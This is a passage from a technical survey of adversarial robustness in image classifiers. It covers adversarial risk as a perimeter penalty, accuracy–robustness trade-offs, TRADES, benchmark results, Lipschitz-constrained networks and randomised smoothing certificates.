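For example, suppose a linear score has weights (1, 4), the input (1, 0.1) has the label +1, and the adversary can change each coordinate by up to 0.2. The score is 1.4. The worst attack subtracts 0.2 from both coordinates, giving the input (0.8, −0.1) and a score of 0.4. One gradient step on the logistic loss at this attacked input, with a step size of 1, changes the weights to about (1.32, 3.96). The same step at the original input would give (1.20, 4.02). The ordinary step increases both weights, whereas the adversarial step reduces the second because the attack made the second input coordinate negative. The $\ell_\infty$ distance from the original input to the boundary rises from 0.28 to 0.33 with the adversarial step and to 0.31 with the ordinary one.

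### From adversarial risk to a perimeter

Bungert and colleagues derive the penalty for two classes and the error count. Let $A$ be the region where the classifier predicts +1 and $A^c$ the region where it predicts −1. They let the adversary move an input by strictly less than $r$, which avoids some technical problems. An example labelled −1 then counts as an error if its distance to $A$ is below $r$, and an example labelled +1 counts if its distance to $A^c$ is below $r$:

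$$L_r(f) = P\{Y=-1,\ \operatorname{dist}(X,A)<r\} + P\{Y=+1,\ \operatorname{dist}(X,A^c)<r\}.$$

As before, these errors consist of inputs that the classifier already gets wrong, which make up $L_0(f)$, and correctly classified inputs close to the boundary. Separating the two groups gives

$$L_r(f) = L_0(f) + r\,\mathrm{Per}_r(A),$$

$$\mathrm{Per}_r(A) = \frac{1}{r}\Big[P\{Y=-1,\ X\notin A,\ \operatorname{dist}(X,A)<r\} + P\{Y=+1,\ X\in A,\ \operatorname{dist}(X,A^c)<r\}\Big].$$

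The two sides are equal for every classifier, so minimising one also minimises the other. Unlike the gradient penalties derived from a first-order expansion, this identity is exact for every $r$ and every norm. It does not hold exactly for the logistic loss used to train networks.

$\mathrm{Per}_r$ resembles a perimeter because it is the probability in a strip on each side of the boundary, divided by the strip's width. It also behaves like a perimeter when regions merge. Two separate unit squares have a total perimeter of 8, but if they share an edge, their union has a perimeter of 6. Bungert and colleagues prove that, similarly, the values of $\mathrm{Per}_r$ for the union and intersection of two regions never add up to more than the values for the regions themselves.

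The perimeter is nonlocal, meaning it depends on the shape of the region at the scale of $r$, so it penalises some irregularities much more than others. On the unit square, for example, a hundred tiny islands exposed far more inputs than a fine saw-tooth. Removing such islands therefore lowers the penalty in adversarial training substantially, while straightening such teeth barely changes it.

The inequality for unions and intersections also makes the minimisation convex if a classifier may output any number between 0 and 1 instead of a definite class. Every local minimum is then a global minimum, and thresholding a solution gives a classifier with the lowest possible adversarial risk. This applies to a search over all possible functions, but training a network remains non-convex because the output depends on the parameters in a complicated way.

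### Very small perturbations

Bungert and Stinson proved that as $r$ shrinks, the nonlocal perimeter converges to an ordinary perimeter weighted by the data density. The weight is less obvious where the density of each class jumps. Suppose inputs are spread along a line with density 1, with the label +1 to the left of zero and −1 to the right. A boundary at zero has a strip of correctly classified inputs on each side, so its nonlocal perimeter is 2. If the boundary moves to the right by slightly more than $r$, the strip on its left contains only inputs that are already misclassified, and the perimeter falls to 1. The shift needed shrinks with $r$, so the limiting weight is 1.

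Bungert and Stinson also show, under further conditions, that classifiers with minimal adversarial risk converge to the Bayes classifier with the smallest weighted perimeter. This would rank classifiers with equal error, which ERM does not do, but the theorem assumes that the data density stays above some positive constant throughout the region. Bayes classifiers can then differ only where both labels are equally likely. The result therefore does not cover the empty space between two well-separated classes, where the position of the boundary matters most for images.

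### Smooth minimisers

For larger $r$, Bungert and colleagues use two operations from image processing, closing and opening, to show what a minimiser can look like. Closing expands a region by $r$ and then shrinks it by $r$, which fills holes and notches too narrow to hold a ball of radius $r$. Opening shrinks the region before expanding it, which deletes islands and spikes too narrow to hold such a ball. Neither operation can increase the adversarial risk.

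The proof is short. Write $A^{+r}$ for the region expanded by $r$ and $A^{-r}$ for the region shrunk by $r$. Then

$$L_r(f) = P\{Y=-1,\ X\in A^{+r}\} + P\{Y=+1,\ X\notin A^{-r}\}.$$

Closing leaves $A^{+r}$ unchanged. It can only add points to $A$, so $A^{-r}$ cannot shrink and the last probability cannot rise. The argument for opening is the same with the classes exchanged. Deleting every island of radius below $r$ therefore does not increase a classifier's adversarial risk, even if the labels inside the islands are correct.

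For $\ell_2$ perturbations, Bungert and colleagues prove that some minimiser has a boundary that is locally the graph of a differentiable function, whose slope changes by at most a constant times the cube root of the distance moved. This holds even when the Bayes classifier has a very irregular boundary. However, it does not bound the curvature, since the graph of $|x|^{4/3}$ meets the condition but has infinite curvature at zero. Bungert and colleagues do not claim that the exponent $1/3$ is the best possible. The strongest result they expect is that the slope changes by at most a constant times the distance, which would bound the curvature.

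Other minimisers may have irregular boundaries. Bungert and colleagues give an example with four data points at the corners of a square of side $2r$, where diagonally opposite corners have the same label. Any classifier that gives the right label throughout the disc of radius $r$ around each point has zero adversarial risk, and its boundary can have any shape outside the four discs. The theorems also apply to a finite training set, so they show that adversarial training has a smooth solution, but they give no reason to expect gradient descent to find it.

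### When a strip is worth keeping

The penalty can also remove correct parts of the boundary. Suppose inputs are spread evenly along a line of length 1. The true label is +1 inside a strip of width $w$ near the middle and −1 elsewhere, with no noise. A classifier can keep the strip, or erase it by predicting −1 everywhere.

- Keeping the strip gives no ordinary errors. If $w$ is at least $2r$, the adversary can flip every input within $r$ of either end of the strip. Each end exposes a length of $2r$, so the adversarial risk is $4r$.
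- Erasing the strip misclassifies all the inputs in it. No boundary remains for the adversary to exploit, so the ordinary error rate and the adversarial risk are both $w$.

If $w$ is below $2r$, keeping the strip adds $w + 2r$ to the adversarial risk, while erasing it adds only $w$. The classifier with the lowest adversarial risk therefore erases every strip narrower than $4r$, which is 0.2 when $r = 0.05$.

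At $r = 0.05$, erasing a strip of width 0.19 lowers the adversarial risk only from 20 to 19 per cent but raises the ordinary error rate from zero to 19 per cent. Minimising adversarial risk can also reduce accuracy when the strip is wide enough to keep. Moving both of the strip's predicted ends inwards by $r$ leaves the adversarial risk at $4r$, because the additional exposed inputs inside the strip replace exposed inputs outside it. The adversarial risk is therefore 20 per cent whether the ordinary error rate is zero or 10 per cent, so minimising it does not favour the more accurate classifier.

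Because the strip touches the other class, some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. In CIFAR-10, however, the classes are far enough apart that a classifier could be robust at the usual perturbation limit and still make no errors on unperturbed images, so the strip argument alone does not explain why adversarial training reduces accuracy there.

### The best achievable rates

Zhang, Peng and Yang extend the choice between keeping and erasing to noisy labels and a finite training set. They assume that the inputs fill the $d$-dimensional unit cube without large gaps or concentrations. The probability $\eta(x)$ of the label +1 has smoothness $\beta$ (roughly, the number of derivatives), and the share of inputs for which $\eta$ is within $t$ of one half is at most a constant times $t^\alpha$. A larger $\alpha$ means fewer inputs with nearly undecided labels. Within certain limits on the two exponents,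 and when $\alpha\beta$ is below 1, the best possible method has a worst-case adversarial excess risk of order

$$n^{-\beta(1+\alpha)/(2\beta+d)} + r^{\beta(1+\alpha)/(\beta+1)}.$$

The first term is the usual error from learning from $n$ examples. The second comes from the attack and remains even if the whole distribution is known. When $\alpha\beta$ is above 1, the second term is $r$.

The exponent of $r$ comes from the same choice as in the strip example. Suppose $\eta$ crosses one half and returns within an interval of length $h$. Smoothness limits its distance from one half to about $h^\beta$, so ignoring the crossing adds excess error of about $h^\beta$ over a length of $h$, or $h^{\beta+1}$ in total. Following the crossing adds a penalty of about $r$, because it creates a boundary. The excess error and the penalty are equal at $h = r^{1/(\beta+1)}$. The condition on undecided labels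 limits the total length of such intervals to about $h^{\alpha\beta}$, so there can be about $h^{\alpha\beta-1}$ of them. Multiplying this number by $r$ gives the second term.

For $\beta = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, an adversary with $r = 0.01$ makes it worthwhile to erase crossings up to about 0.1 long, ten times the size of the attack. Ignoring constants, the attack adds $0.01^{0.75}$, or about 0.03, to the risk. Zhang, Peng and Yang achieve the best rate by fitting a separate polynomial in each small neighbourhood of the input space. Their neighbourhoods are at least of order $r^{1/(\beta+1)}$ wide, whereas those in Peng and Yang's regression analysis are of order $r$. The classification method smooths more because a tiny error in the estimated probability can create an extra piece of boundary.

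If the smoothness of $\eta$ differs between coordinates, the first term depends on a kind of average smoothness, but the second depends only on the roughest coordinate. Making $\eta$ smoother in every other direction may reduce the number of examples needed, but it does not change the order of the second term, which comes from the attack.

These results also make the trade-off between accuracy and robustness precise. Zhang, Peng and Yang cap the ordinary excess risk and ask how low the adversarial excess risk can then be. For some radii, no method can achieve the best rate for both. In their example, with $d = 1$, $\beta = 1$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $r = n^{-1/2}$, the best adversarial rate is $n^{-3/8}$. Requiring the best ordinary rate as well raises it to $n^{-1/3}$. The conflict is mild, since the two adversarial rates differ by a factor of $n^{1/24}$, which is about 1.8 for a million examples.

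The theory is of little use for photographs, because its assumptions make learning almost impossible in so many dimensions. With the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$, 50,000 examples and $d = 3{,}072$, the first term is 0.99, ignoring constants, so the attack adds little to a risk that is already as high as it can be. The theory is more useful for data with few variables. Zhang, Peng and Yang tested a version of their polynomial method on 569 breast tumours described by three measurements. They rescaled each measurement to lie between 0 and 1, then averaged the test error over 17 attack sizes from 0 to 0.08. Their method averaged 6.35 per cent, compared with 6.79 per cent for adversarially trained networks and 7.01 per cent for TRADES, a variant of adversarial training.

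### How TRADES splits the loss

Hongyang Zhang and colleagues proposed TRADES in 2019 to control the balance between accuracy and robustness. It starts from the same split of adversarial risk into ordinary error and boundary error, which is $r\,\mathrm{Per}_r(A)$ in the notation above. TRADES replaces each part with a smooth loss and minimises the average over training examples of

$$\ell(s(x_i),y_i) + \lambda \max_{\|x'-x_i\|\le r} D\big(p(x_i),\,p(x')\big).$$

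Here $p(x)$ is the list of predicted class probabilities, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two such lists differ. If the network gives the correct one of two classes a probability of 0.9 on the original image and 0.6 on the attacked image, the ordinary loss is 0.105 and the divergence is 0.226. With $\lambda = 6$, the total is 1.46, most of which penalises the difference between the two predictions.

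The divergence does not use the label. An image that the network confidently misclassifies, both with and without an attack, adds nothing to the second term. In this respect, TRADES penalises something closer to boundary volume, which depends only on the classifier and the inputs, than to the exact boundary error.

In the strip example, a smaller weight on the boundary error protects accuracy but leaves more inputs open to attack. Suppose we minimise the ordinary error plus $\lambda$ times the boundary error, using exact error counts. At $\lambda = 1$ this is the adversarial risk, and strips narrower than $4r$ disappear. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the threshold falls to $2r$, and a wider strip keeps its ends in the correct places. At $\lambda = 2$ the threshold rises to $6r$, and the best classifier moves both ends of a surviving strip by $r$. With $r = 0.05$, the narrowest surviving strip is 0.1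 wide at $\lambda = 0.5$, 0.2 at $\lambda = 1$ and 0.3 at $\lambda = 2$.

### The new objective is still a training average

Adversarial training checks the classifier throughout a ball around each training example, whereas ERM checks it only at the example. But both objectives are averages over the same $n$ examples, and a network can overfit either. For CIFAR-10 at the usual $\ell_\infty$ limit, the balls around all 50,000 training images fill less than $10^{-3600}$ of the space of possible images. Real photographs occupy only a small part of that space, but a new one still falls inside a ball only if it is almost identical to a training image.

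With wrong labels, the adversarial objective can fail in the same way as ERM. To classify a mislabelled example as labelled under every attack, a network must give the wrong class to the whole ball of radius $r$ around it. An attack can then move any correctly labelled example within $2r$ into that ball. If there are at least two such examples, the training objective is lower when the network ignores the wrong label, so adversarial training resists label noise where the data are dense. If there are none, the network can fit the wrong label without increasing the loss on correctly labelled examples.

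CIFAR-10 is in the second situation. Yang and colleagues found that training images with different labels, including any with wrong labels, are at least 0.212 apart, well above $2r = 0.063$. A flexible enough network can therefore fit every wrong label and still have zero adversarial training error. This helps explain why adversarial training on MNIST still memorised most of the randomised labels in Sanyal and colleagues' experiment. The regions that such a network assigns to wrong labels would also be larger than the narrow spikes that ERM allows, because each must contain a full ball of radius $r$.

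During adversarial training, accuracy under attack often peaks and then declines on test images while it keeps rising on training images. Researchers call this robust overfitting, and Rice, Wong and Kolter found that it is why early stopping helps. Wrong labels are probably not the only cause, since even correctly labelled images constrain the boundary only near themselves.

Robust classification can also need more examples than ordinary classification. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses a model by Schmidt and colleagues in which each class is a Gaussian cloud, centred at $\theta^*$ for the label +1 and at $-\theta^*$ for −1. In this model, a single example can be enough for good ordinary accuracy, but the number of extra examples needed for robust accuracy grows with the dimension $d$, roughly as $\sqrt{d}/\log d$.

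In this example, $\theta^*$ has 10,000 coordinates, each +1 or −1, and the added noise has a standard deviation of 10. A simple linear classifier uses the average of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label, as its weight vector. The table gives its approximate accuracy on new inputs, with and without an $\ell_\infty$ attack of size 0.2.

| Training examples | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
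|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 27% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 92% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

When a classifier is trained on one example, its weights are mostly noise. The contributions of these noisy weights largely cancel on a new input, so the classifier is usually right, but an adversary can change the input so that they all add up. Training on more examples averages out the noise and makes the same adversary much less effective.

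Wang and colleagues prove that on the order of $\sqrt{d}$ unlabelled examples can close the gap in this model. A classifier trained on the labelled examples labels the others, and a second classifier learns from those newly labelled examples. To keep comparisons fair, many papers on adversarial training use altered copies of the training images instead of outside data. These copies are not independent examples, so the theorem does not guarantee the same benefit from them.

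### Current robust accuracy

Bunzel compared 186 defended models from RobustBench in July 2026. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255 was MeanSparse, a 94-layer network with a robust accuracy of 75.28 per cent. The best ImageNet model at a limit of 4/255 had a robust accuracy of 62.12 per cent and an accuracy of 78.80 per cent on unaltered images. Both robust accuracies are upper bounds from AutoAttack. The CIFAR-10 entries date from 2024 or earlier, so newer models outside this list may do better.

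The table gives averages for each benchmark. The last column compares each defended model with an undefended network of the same or a similar design, to separate the effect of the training method from that of the architecture.

| Benchmark and limit | Models | Accuracy, unaltered | Robust accuracy | Accuracy lost, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 3.50 |
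| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.59 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.52 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 17.47 |

About half of these comparisons use a model of similar design because no figure exists for the same design. With only exact matches included, the average accuracy losses become 4.0 to 14.0 points. Only two defended models were more accurate than their undefended counterparts, each by about 0.4 points.

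On CIFAR-10, the loss of accuracy is smaller for the weaker $\ell_2$ attack, as one would expect if a larger $r$ erases more of the correct boundary. But the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 average 93.65 per cent accuracy on unaltered images, about six points above the mean for all 98 defended models. Larger networks or additional training data may have helped these ten, so the comparison doesn't isolate a cause. It does suggest that much of the loss of accuracy comes from how networks learn and not from a fixed conflict between accuracy and robustness at these perturbation limits.

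### Smoothing the change towards the boundary

Some recent variants of adversarial training try to recover accuracy by changing how a network's output varies between an image and its attacked version. Standard adversarial training encourages the same output for both. Wang and Liu argue that encouraging this too strongly can leave the boundary in the wrong place.

Wang and Liu's evidence comes from 18-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10. They measured how much an attack changed a network's class scores, and compared images on which the attack succeeded with those on which it failed. After ordinary training, random perturbations changed the scores more on images where they caused an error. After adversarial training, projected gradient descent changed the scores less on the images where it succeeded. They conclude that the network's scores for these images were already stable, even too stable,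 and that the attack succeeded because the images were too close to the decision boundary.

The measurements fit that conclusion but do not establish that excessive stability moved the boundary. An image whose correct class leads by 0.5 is misclassified if an attack reduces the lead by 0.8, while an image with a lead of 3 is still classified correctly after a reduction of 1.5. Successful attacks can therefore involve smaller reductions because the images were harder to classify from the start.

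Robust Perception Adversarial Training adds a term that pushes the scores to change in proportion to the perturbation. For example, a quarter of the way from the original image to the attacked one, the scores should have made a quarter of their total change. The term drives the second derivative of the scores along the attack direction towards zero, so it is related to the curvature penalty in CURE. However, it penalises curvature in the network's outputs instead of its loss, and the network still trains on attacked images.

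Wang and colleagues began with a different experiment on the same kind of network. They identified correctly classified training images that an attack of only 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual limit, could cause the network to misclassify. Reducing the training perturbation for these images to 0.8/255, or to zero, had almost no effect on final robustness, and a suitably reduced perturbation improved accuracy on unaltered images. Reducing it for the remaining images made the network much less robust.

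The perimeter formula suggests one reason. An image that stays within $r$ of the boundary counts as an error whether its distance is $r/10$ or $r/2$, so attacking it at full strength helps only if training can move the boundary more than $r$ away from it. A smooth loss still pushes the boundary away from such an image, which may distort the boundary elsewhere without making the image safe.

Robust Alignment Adversarial Training therefore uses weaker attacks on images close to the boundary. It also makes two altered copies of each image, attacks both, and mixes the attacked copies as mixup does. It trains the network so that its prediction for the mixture matches the same mixture of its predictions for the two unattacked copies. This encourages predictions to change gradually across a region around the image, not only along a single attack direction.

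Both papers attribute the loss of accuracy partly to adversarial training making the boundary more complicated. Paiton and colleagues measured a flatter boundary near images after adversarial training, so any added complexity probably lies further away. Both methods improved accuracy and robustness together on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet, according to their developers. The tests used networks with 18 to 34 layers, and it is unknown whether the much larger networks at the top of RobustBench would also improve.

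## Training methods that guarantee a distance to the boundary

Two approaches give each prediction a certified radius. Lipschitz-constrained networks limit how fast the scores can change, and randomised smoothing classifies an input by a vote over noisy copies of it. A third approach, so far purely theoretical, guarantees a small boundary volume for Gaussian inputs. Adversarial training gives no guarantee, because its attacks can miss harmful perturbations.

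A stable prediction can still be wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy, which is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and with a certified radius of at least a chosen size. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

### How layer bounds multiply

A network applies its layers one after another. If one layer can stretch the distance between two inputs by a factor of at most 2 and the next by at most 3, the two together can stretch it by at most 6. For $m$ layers with Lipschitz constants $L_1, \dots, L_m$, the constant of the whole network satisfies

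$$L \le L_1 L_2 \cdots L_m.$$

The Lipschitz constant of a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix is the matrix's largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can scale a vector's length. The ReLU activation has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

The product can be far larger than the true constant. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the bound is 4, but together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. With ten such pairs, the bound exceeds a million. The product is exact only if every layer stretches most in the direction that the previous layers stretched most.

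Training can keep the bound on a network's Lipschitz constant small. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) reports a certified bound of 140.6 for an ordinary MNIST network and about 10 for two constrained ones, with test accuracies between 96.5 and 97.8 per cent. Part of that reduction could come from smaller scores, which would not move the decision boundary.

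Most designs fix every layer's Lipschitz constant at 1, usually with orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to train such matrices. The first adds a penalty to the training loss that pushes each matrix towards orthogonality, but rarely makes it exactly orthogonal. The second trains unconstrained parameters and uses a formula to convert them into an orthogonal matrix. The third uses an optimiser that moves only from one orthogonal matrix to another.

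If $L = 1$, the certified radius is the gap between the two highest scores divided by $\sqrt{2}$. Moving the input a distance $t$ moves the list of scores by at most $t$. The gap shrinks fastest when the highest score falls and the second-highest rises by $t/\sqrt{2}$ each, which shrinks it by $\sqrt{2}\,t$. A large gap does not guarantee a large radius if the slope is unknown. Near a CIFAR-10 image that Brau and colleagues plotted, an ordinary 56-layer network had a gap of 10.2 that vanished within a distance of about 0.07, while a network with $L = 1$ had a certified radius of about 0.24.

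### Why constrained networks are hard to fit

Since a network with $L = 1$ can still memorise random labels, as Béthune and colleagues' did, training must also widen the score gaps. To certify a radius $\varepsilon$ when $L = 1$, the correct class must lead by more than $\sqrt{2}\,\varepsilon$, so one suitable loss is

$$\max\big(0,\; \sqrt{2}\,\varepsilon - \text{lead of the correct class}\big).$$

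Another method subtracts a fixed amount from the correct class's score before computing the usual loss, so that this score has to exceed the others by that amount. Some newer losses put less weight on images where the correct class already has a large lead, which leaves more of the network's capacity for the other images.

These constraints reduce accuracy. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) observe in *LipNeXt* that Lipschitz-constrained networks often underfit even CIFAR-100. One difficulty is that once a layer shrinks the difference between two images, later layers cannot restore it, because no layer may amplify differences. ReLU often shrinks differences. For example, it turns −0.3 and 0.1, which are 0.4 apart, into 0 and 0.1. Many designs therefore use activations that preserve more of the difference, such as sorting values or taking the absolute values of some of them. Standard attention,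 the central operation of transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

Hu and colleagues replaced convolutions with a simpler operation that shifts some of the image's internal features by one position and mixes them using orthogonal matrices. Both steps preserve lengths and need little computation, which allowed networks with one to two billion parameters. In tests on 400 ImageNet classes, widening a 32-layer network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy at an $\ell_2$ radius of 1 from 22.9 to 30.0 per cent. This gain agrees in direction with the law of robustness, under which smooth fits need many parameters.

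Adding parameters did not always improve certified accuracy on small datasets. On CIFAR-10, increasing the network from 64 million to 256 million parameters raised accuracy on unaltered images from 81.5 to 85.0 per cent but lowered certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255 from 45.9 to 43.3 per cent. Hu and colleagues attributed the drop to robust overfitting and countered it by adding images from a generative model to the training set.

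### A vote over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing can turn any classifier $f$ into a new one, $g$, without constraining its layers. It adds independent Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, runs $f$ on each copy, and predicts the class with the most votes:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_k P\{f(x+\xi) = k\},$$

where each coordinate of the noise $\xi$ has standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $p_A$ be the winning class's share of the vote and $p_B$ the runner-up's. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no $\ell_2$ perturbation shorter than

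$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can change the prediction of $g$. Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard Gaussian variable stays below with probability $p$.

Suppose $\sigma = 0.5$, and the classifier labels 80 per cent of the noisy copies "cat" and 15 per cent "dog". Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.80) = 0.84$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.15) = -1.04$, the certified radius is $0.25 \times 1.88$, or 0.47.

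*Provable Robust Classification via Learned Smoothed Densities* (Saremi and Srivastava, 2020) explains that the formula is exact for a flat boundary. If the boundary is at distance $m$, noise leaves the input on its own side with probability $p_A = \Phi(m/\sigma)$. With two classes the formula simplifies to $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, which equals $m$. So no general formula can guarantee a larger distance from the vote shares of $f$ alone.

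Smoothing is also a kind of Lipschitz constraint. Brau and colleagues point out that, for any original classifier, $\Phi^{-1}$ of any class's vote share has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/\sigma$ in the input. The gap between two classes' values can therefore change at a rate of at most $2/\sigma$, and dividing the gap by this rate gives the formula of Cohen and colleagues.

A program has to estimate the vote shares from a finite number of copies, so the certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence. If all 10,000 copies agree, one can be 99.9 per cent confident that $p_A$ is at least 0.9993, which gives a radius of 3.2σ. Using 100,000 copies raises the largest possible radius only to 3.8σ. A Lipschitz-constrained network, by contrast, needs just one pass to produce its certificate.

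### What averaging removes

Averaging removes small islands because few noisy copies land inside them. In the earlier example of a hundred islands of radius 0.001 on a square, noise with $\sigma = 0.02$ puts only about 0.1 per cent of copies inside an island, even when the original point is at its centre. The surrounding class therefore gets a large majority of the votes.

The vote removes narrow regions whether or not they are correct. Suppose a true class occupies a strip of width $w$, with the other class on both sides. For a point in the middle of the strip, the share of noisy copies that stay inside is $2\Phi(w/2\sigma) - 1$, which is below one half if $w$ is less than about $1.35\sigma$. With $\sigma = 0.02$, smoothing erases every correct strip narrower than 0.027. Lange and colleagues call this the main obstacle to using smoothing beyond flat boundaries, because noise strong enough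 to remove the harmful islands can also cause many errors.

Noise also moves an image much further in high dimensions. For a CIFAR-10 photograph and $\sigma = 0.5$, the distance is about 28, with little variation. If one class occupied a ball of radius 25 around the photograph and another class surrounded the ball, almost every noisy copy would land outside the ball, and the vote would assign the photograph to the surrounding class. The original classifier must therefore recognise images that are very different from clean photographs.

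Training on noisy images lets randomized smoothing guarantee a distance to the boundary for more images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares standard training with training on noisy images for smoothing with Laplace noise, which suits the $\ell_1$ norm (the sum of the absolute changes). At an $\ell_1$ radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, one established method certified 10.6 per cent of images after standard training, about the rate of guessing, and 55.7 per cent after training with noise.

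Another solution is to remove the noise with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, before classifying each copy. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports that the generator can estimate the noise wrongly and produce images unlike those the classifier was trained on, especially at the high noise levels needed to certify large radii. Retraining the classifier to handle such images gave a certified accuracy of 92.0 per cent on MNIST at an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.25, compared with 89.8 per cent for the best earlier method tested.

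### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The table gives the certified accuracies that Hu and colleagues report for two recent Lipschitz-constrained networks. Lai and colleagues designed BRONet. All radii are in the $\ell_2$ norm, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Dataset | Radius | BRONet (2025) | LipNeXt (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 78.3% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72/255 | 67.4% | 68.6% |
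| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 54.5% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 36/255 | 49.1% | 55.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 108/255 | 27.2% | 28.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 36/255 | 29.0% | 35.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 108/255 | 12.1% | 18.0% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | 40.7% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | not reported | 22.4% |

Both networks were trained on generated images as well as real ones for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and BRONet was also trained on them for ImageNet. LipNeXt is much larger, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of its design. On unaltered images, the LipNeXt model for CIFAR-10 had an accuracy of 92.7 per cent. The two ImageNet models, trained separately for the two radii, had accuracies of 57.0 per cent for the smaller radius and 41.0 per cent for the larger, so the larger guarantee came with a large loss of ordinary accuracy.

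These radii are small. A perturbation of length 108/255 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 photograph changes each pixel value by about 2/255, so the certificate covers $\ell_\infty$ attacks only up to about that size, a quarter of the usual limit.

Robust accuracy measured by attacks is higher. Bunzel's 20 defended CIFAR-10 models averaged 76.36 per cent at an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5, slightly above 108/255. That average is an upper bound because the attacks may have missed some successful perturbations. LipNeXt's 55.8 per cent is a lower bound because its certificate may be too loose to prove robustness on some images where the network is robust. Both effects may contribute to the gap, as may differences between the networks.

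Certificates from different smoothing methods are also hard to compare. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing* reports certified accuracy of 86.1 per cent on CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_1$ radius of 0.5 and 81.0 per cent at 3.0, compared with 69.8 and 29.2 per cent for the best earlier method in its comparison. These figures are not comparable with certificates for the network itself, because the method saves sampling by calculating the effect of noise on a locally linear approximation of the network. An $\ell_1$ limit also allows fewer perturbations than an $\ell_2$ limit of the same size. Small test sets add further uncertainty. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) tests only 250 ImageNet images, which gives a standard error of up to about three percentage points.

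A certificate can be wrong even when the theorem behind it is valid, if the program rounds its numbers or underestimates $L$. A common method for computing the largest singular value approaches it from below, so stopping early underestimates $L$ and makes the certified radius too large. An underestimate of 1 per cent in each of 32 layers inflates the radius by 38 per cent. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in one widely cited certifier. In one demonstration, the certifier certified 98.42 per cent of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded on more images than the certified percentage implied. Brau and colleagues raise a similar concern about LipNeXt, because it trains with low-precision arithmetic and its Lipschitz constant is 1 only if the matrices stay orthogonal.

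### Why polynomial regression can return a fragile classifier

A certificate for a trained network leaves open whether a learning algorithm can find an accurate classifier with a small boundary volume in the first place. Lange and colleagues prove that one can when the inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution. They compare their algorithm with all two-class classifiers that satisfy

$$B_r(f) \le Kr \quad \text{for every } r > 0,$$

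where $K$ is a fixed number of at least 1. A single flat boundary satisfies this with $K = 1$. Let $\mathrm{opt}_K$ be the lowest error rate of any such classifier. The labels may be noisy or follow no simple rule, in which case $\mathrm{opt}_K$ is above zero.

Ordinary polynomial regression can reach an error rate of at most $\mathrm{opt}_K + \varepsilon$. It fits a polynomial to the 0/1 labels by minimising the average absolute error, then predicts 1 wherever the polynomial exceeds a threshold. This works because a low-degree polynomial can approximate any classifier whose $K$ is small. The required degree is about $K^2/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring constants and logarithms.

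The fitted polynomial can be much less robust than the classifier it approximates. For $K = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, its degree is about 100, so it can cross the threshold up to 100 times along a straight line, even if the original classifier's boundary crosses that line only once. The extra crossings can enclose thin bands that contain little probability and so barely affect accuracy. These bands can still lie close to many inputs, so a small perturbation can change their classification. The earlier classifier based on the product of a hundred coordinates is an example of a fragile polynomial of the same degree.

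Lange and Vasilyan solved the problem in 2025 for targets with one flat boundary. They added limits on noise sensitivity to the regression, then changed a point's label if too many noisy copies of the point received a different label. This correction is a form of smoothing and fails on thin regions of the target. For example, it erases a band between two parallel planes only $r/100$ apart, even when erasing it exceeds the permitted error $\varepsilon$.

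### The extra coordinate

To avoid this, Lange and colleagues control how much the polynomial $p$ varies near each input. Suppose $p$ ranges from 0.3 to 0.5 within distance $r$ of an input. If we choose the threshold at random between 0 and 1, a boundary appears within that distance with probability 0.2. When $p$ stays between 0 and 1, the expected boundary volume is therefore the average range of $p$ within distance $r$.

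Finding the exact highest and lowest values of a polynomial within a ball is generally computationally intractable. Limiting the polynomial's slope everywhere would be easy, but an accurate classifier needs one that rises steeply near the boundary. TRADES penalises changes in a network's output near each training example. It avoids the difficulty by using an attack to search for the largest change, so it gives no guarantee.

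Lange and colleagues add one coordinate, $a$, and fit a polynomial $Q(x,a)$. The predictor is $Q(x,0)$, and the extra coordinate stands in for distance to the boundary. By their account, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model proposed this method. The key constraint is that $Q$ must rise at least as fast in $a$ as it changes in any direction of $x$:

$$\|\nabla_x Q(x,a)\|_2 \le \frac{\partial Q}{\partial a}(x,a).$$

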